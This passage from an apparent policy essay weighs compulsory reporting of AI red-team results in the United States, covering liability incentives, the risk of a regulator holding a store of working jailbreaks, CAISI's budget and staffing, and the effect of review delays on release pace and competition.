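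Most of the evidence that such fears change behaviour is indirect. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that OpenAI testified in April 2026 for SB 3444, a bill to limit developers' liability for mass harm, and later backed away from it. Anthropic opposed the bill, which its spokesperson called a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". OpenAI's testimony suggests that liability worries at least one large developer, but not that OpenAI tested less because of it.

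The law also gives developers a reason to test. According to van der Merwe and colleagues, courts generally treat a failure to follow industry safety standards as strong evidence of negligence. Large developers now publish long accounts of their red-teaming, so a rival that did none would be easy to sue. The greater danger is probably that developers would test least where no standard exists yet, such as for a new kind of threat. A regulator would most want to hear about those tests.

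Reporting rules in other fields have had mixed results. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) cites research showing that voluntary cybersecurity disclosures are often incomplete and that formal reporting can make them more specific and useful. *Outsider Oversight* (2022) describes a study in which compulsory disclosure of food inspection results made businesses comply better with safety rules, but other studies found similar schemes ineffective. One scheme for grading restaurants drew inspectors away from more serious hazards. Compulsory reporting could likewise leave a developer's few expert red-teamers producing required figures instead of looking for new problems.

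### Protecting the report or requiring the test

Van der Merwe and colleagues suggest three changes to the law. Legislators could require companies to investigate and document certain risks, declare that doing so counts as evidence of care, or impose strict liability, which makes a developer pay for harm however careful it was. With strict liability, a developer would gain nothing in court from not knowing about a risk. But strict liability could discourage useful products, and no kind of liability gives a company enough reason to avoid a catastrophe that would cost more than it owns.

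Computer security offers a precedent for legal protection. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) reports that a draft federal AI bill would extend existing liability protections for organisations that share information about cyber threats. But much of that information concerns what attackers are doing, whereas a red-team report describes weaknesses in the company's own product. A company therefore has more to fear from sharing a red-team report, and the public has more reason to object to legal protection.

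*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes a larger trade, in which developers who choose to be certified by private bodies that the government authorises and oversees would be protected from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. This would give developers a strong reason to accept outside examination. But safeguard tests address this same misuse, so people hurt with the help of a jailbroken model could lose their claim against its developer. Van der Merwe and colleagues also warn that even conditional protection weakens the incentive to do more than the rules require, and could freeze safety practices while the field is still young.

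A narrower law could stop courts from using the report as evidence but leave the developer liable for its conduct. If the law also protected the records behind the report, a developer could keep an embarrassing transcript out of court by attaching it to a filing. If it didn't, lawyers could learn the same facts from the transcript, and the developer would still have a reason not to run the test. This kind of protection would therefore make reports franker but do little to increase testing.

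A law could control the amount of testing directly by requiring a minimum. In the example above, a rule requiring 1,000 attacks would remove the advantage of stopping at 100. But somebody would have to keep the minimum up to date, and a developer could meet it with unskilled attackers. A sensible law would probably combine a minimum for known threats with some protection for whatever a developer finds in further testing.

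Neither remedy stops a developer from describing a bad result mildly. The FRONTIER bill, now before the U.S. House of Representatives, would forbid developers from knowingly giving a false impression in a release report, but would exempt reasonable statements made in good faith. To enforce this, officials would need to hear from someone who had seen the tests. California's SB 53 already protects employees who report concerns. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes also protecting outside testers from lawsuits and from losing their accounts, if they follow agreed rules and don't misuse what they find. Developers could promise this by contract without waiting for a law.

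### A store of working jailbreaks

A regulator that collected complete records from every developer would hold in one place working jailbreaks, the dangerous answers they produced and details of each company's weakest safeguards. At present, someone would have to steal these records from each company separately. Some people would want such a collection, since Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members in jailbreaking.

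The United States appears to have lost a similar collection before. In 2017 a group called the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools widely attributed to the NSA, and attackers used one of them to spread WannaCry, malicious software that locked computers in hospitals across England. Microsoft had already issued a patch, but many organisations hadn't installed it. Developers could block stolen jailbreaks faster than those organisations patched their computers, but any instructions a model had written for making a pathogen would be just as useful after the developer updated a classifier.

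The FRONTIER bill would limit access to incident and risk reports to officials with a specific need to know, but it would also let all fifty state attorneys general ask to receive them. It would exempt the private verifiers' assessments from freedom of information requests, but that exemption covers only material submitted under the section on verifiers. Developers would submit their own unredacted release reports under a different section, so they would have to rely on general exemptions such as the one for trade secrets.

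A regulator could avoid much of the risk by leaving the prompts and harmful answers with the developer. The regulator would keep the test plans, the counts and an index of the records, and its staff would read the rest on the developer's premises. But in an emergency, officials would have to ask the company under suspicion for the evidence.

The public would still have to decide whether to believe the regulator. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* recommends publishing combined results and giving affected organisations and authorised reviewers controlled access to the details. Restricting access to the details limits misuse and keeps developers from training on the prompts. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), which discusses reviews that developers host, sets out several levels of publication, from none to an edited report.

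| What the public would see | Proposed or discussed in | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| That a review took place, with its purpose and dates | *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* | Readers learn nothing about the result |
| A rating on a standard scale | *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* | Ratings are comparable only if the reviews had similar scope and methods |
| A report from which the developer may ask to remove sensitive details | *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* | Developers may be less willing to take part |
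| Combined test results, with details for authorised reviewers | *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* | Everyone else has to trust those reviewers |
| How many jailbreaks people found in each model, how severe they were and how long repairs took | Barton-Cooper and Gleave | A model that more people attack will look worse |

Combined results with controlled access seem the best of these options for dangerous subjects, so long as the reviewers can publicly disagree with the regulator. The edited report is better for everything else. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, an analysis for the Institute for Security and Technology, Khan (2026) points out that exceptions for security and trade secrets can cover almost anything. She recommends giving the regulator a full copy and letting someone other than the developer settle disputes over what to remove. The FRONTIER bill does this for the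 verifiers' reports and gives the Under Secretary 30 days to review a disputed redaction.

### Forty-three salaries

Reports are useful only if someone competent reads them. CAISI has about $15 million for the 2026 fiscal year. According to IFP, a Washington think tank, this consists of up to $10 million from Congress and part of a two-year, $10 million loan from a government technology fund. IFP puts the full cost of a technical employee at about $350,000 a year. At that rate, the budget would pay for about 43 people, with nothing left for computing.

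Nearly everyone who has studied the question wants a larger budget for CAISI, but the amounts differ. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) describes a committee vote in June on a bill that would give CAISI a permanent legal basis. Representative Obernolte, the sponsor, called the bill's funding "insufficient" and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million a year, but withdrew it, saying nobody could yet know the right figure. Sexton wants at least $100 million and says the America First Policy Institute does too. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* estimates the cost of a more ambitious version with its own high-security computing facilities.

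| Budget | Amount per year |
|---|---|
| CAISI's funding in 2026 | About $15 million |
| Committee bill, 2027 to 2032 | $20 million |
| IFP's estimate for a limited CAISI | $26 million |
| President's request for 2027 | $27 million |
| IFP's estimate for all of CAISI's assigned tasks | $84 million |
| Obernolte's withdrawn amendment | $100 million |
| Federation of American Scientists' enlarged centre | $67 million to $155 million, plus $155 million to $275 million to set up |

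The committee bill would authorise the $20 million, but Congress would still have to appropriate it. IFP's $84 million covers the tasks in the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, such as writing standards and studying foreign models. Those tasks don't include reading compulsory reports from every large developer, so a reporting law would either cost more or displace some of them.

The pace of releases makes the shortage worse. R&D World (2026) cites a tracker that put the median gap between a leading developer's frontier releases at 49 days in 2026, down from about 170 in 2023. Khan counts roughly five frontier developers. If each released a model every 49 days and CAISI spent 30 days reviewing each model, CAISI would have about three reviews under way at any time. If all 43 of its people worked only on these reviews, each review would have about 14 people.

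Khan examines a proposal that OpenAI published in June, under which CAISI would have to evaluate the most capable models before release. CAISI could recommend changes but could not block a release, and if it missed a legal deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty. The requirement would therefore depend on CAISI having enough staff to meet its deadlines, and would be weakest when the agency was busiest. A developer that ignored CAISI's findings would have to publish them with its response, and could still face lawsuits. Khan thinks this would work for most risks but not for catastrophes, which a later lawsuit can't undo.

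She proposes funding CAISI to match its workload, or giving it a limited extension when it runs late. But an underfunded agency might need the extension every time, causing the delays developers fear. Under Anthropic's rival proposal, the government could block or reverse a release, so a shortage of staff could hold up a harmless model.

More money would not solve every problem. Khan considers computing relatively cheap and sees the main constraint as a shortage of experts, whom industry pays far more. Most people with the right skills have worked at a frontier developer, and many will want to return. Rules can stop them from judging a former employer or joining a company they have just examined, but the stricter the rules, the fewer people will apply.

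### Who sets the threshold and who applies it

Under Executive Order 14409, the director of the NSA sets the classified threshold and applies it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that this leaves no outside experts able to catch a mistake. The NSA is also not impartial, since it reportedly pressed for export controls on Anthropic's models before Fable 5 came out.

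The Federation suggests bringing in federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. They have secure facilities and cleared staff, and they don't depend on developers for money. The Federation concedes that an extra assessor would take time and resources, but considers this manageable. A more serious weakness is that these centres work under contract to the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, so they would be much less independent of the agency they were checking than of the developers.

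Sexton worries that officials will judge companies by their relations with the White House. He asks whether they would have issued an order like June's over a jailbreak of GPT-5.5, or whether they were predisposed to punish Anthropic after its falling-out with the Department of War. He considers the two companies' models similar in ability. Officials did not, so the different treatment doesn't prove bias. But they never fully explained their reasons, and outsiders have no good way to rule bias out.

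If CAISI decided which models developers could release, it would do so under the supervision of the same White House. Sexton also worries about how slow agencies such as the Food and Drug Administration can be, citing its recent approval of a sunscreen ingredient that Europeans and Asians had used for years. He considers the FRONTIER bill's private verifiers as an alternative. They could be quicker and further from politics, but the developers they examine would pay them, and they would have more trouble getting classified information. He adds that the bill doesn't require anyone to decide beforehand whether a model should be released.

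Supporters see the choice of verifiers as a strength. King, of the Foundation for American Innovation, likes the bill because it doesn't write detailed technical standards into law. Fathom argues that competing verifiers will improve their methods, and that the government can revoke a verifier's licence if its work is inadequate. Competition could also reward leniency, for the reason *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* gives. The bill calls for rules on conflicts of interest and a yearly report to Congress on the verifiers' independence. But it would make verifiers nearly immune from lawsuits over catastrophes, with an exception for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct. The threat of losing their licences would have to keep verifiers careful, and the government would need its own skilled staff to make that threat credible.

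Khan doubts that the country needs private verifiers yet. They make sense when there are too many assessments for the government to handle, but with about five developers, the government could do the work itself. She accepts that a mix of government and private verification may be reasonable as the number of models grows.

The bill offers some protection against arbitrary orders. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan, the Secretary of Commerce would have to justify an emergency order at a hearing if the developer asked for one, and courts could review it. A final order would lapse after 90 days unless the Secretary made a new finding. But the Secretary, a political appointee, could act even if the Under Secretary responsible for AI security disagreed. Also, only orders based on imminent catastrophic risk must follow the bill's procedure, so a Secretary might still try export controls on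 other grounds, such as the military use that Lutnick cited in June.

### Slower releases and fewer competitors

One argument against compulsory reporting is that it would delay releases. A 30-day wait would take up about 60 percent of the 49 days between a developer's releases, and the 90 days that R&D World gives as the earlier figure for Trump's order would have been longer than the whole interval. Delay can also harm safety, because vulnerabilities that a new model could help fix stay open longer. Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox with the help of Claude Mythos. Chinese developers also publish capable models that cost far less to use, so if American releases slowed, some customers would move to models that no American agency had examined.

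OpenAI accepts compulsory evaluation but argues against letting the evaluator block a release. It wants developers to be able to improve their models in small, frequent steps, and would rather have several sources of expertise than "a single institutional gatekeeper". Simon Mattias Koser, co-founder of the AI startup Tzafon, told R&D World that the pace of releases is the reason to have voluntary agreements, which at least let the government measure progress and risk.

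These are good arguments against making every release wait for permission. They are much weaker against requiring developers to hand over results they already have, because officials can read those after the release. Under the FRONTIER bill, for example, a developer would not have to wait for an answer to its release report.

The second complaint is that only large companies can afford the paperwork. Khan compares audits and evaluations to a tollbooth that a startup reaches just as it enters the frontier. The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte replies that the bill leaves smaller innovators alone because it ties its requirements to heavy spending on AI. If compliance takes 20 people at IFP's figure of $350,000 each, it would cost $7 million a year. A company that had just reached the bill's threshold of $1 billion over three years would spend about 2 percent of its yearly AI budget on that team.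 At the $10 billion threshold, the share would be 0.2 percent. The smaller company's share is ten times as large, but 2 percent is unlikely to decide whether it can compete. Auditors' fees would add to the cost, and a few duties apply to any developer of a large enough model, whatever it spends.

Large developers could gain a bigger advantage by helping to write the tests. Khan expects CAISI to need their expertise, and warns that if the industry writes the benchmarks, even a neutral law based on them would in effect be the industry's own. She wants CAISI to publish its methods, have outsiders validate them and keep the final say over the text. CAISI couldn't publish the methods behind a classified benchmark, so if the largest companies helped to design one, a smaller rival that failed it couldn't find out whether the test was fair.
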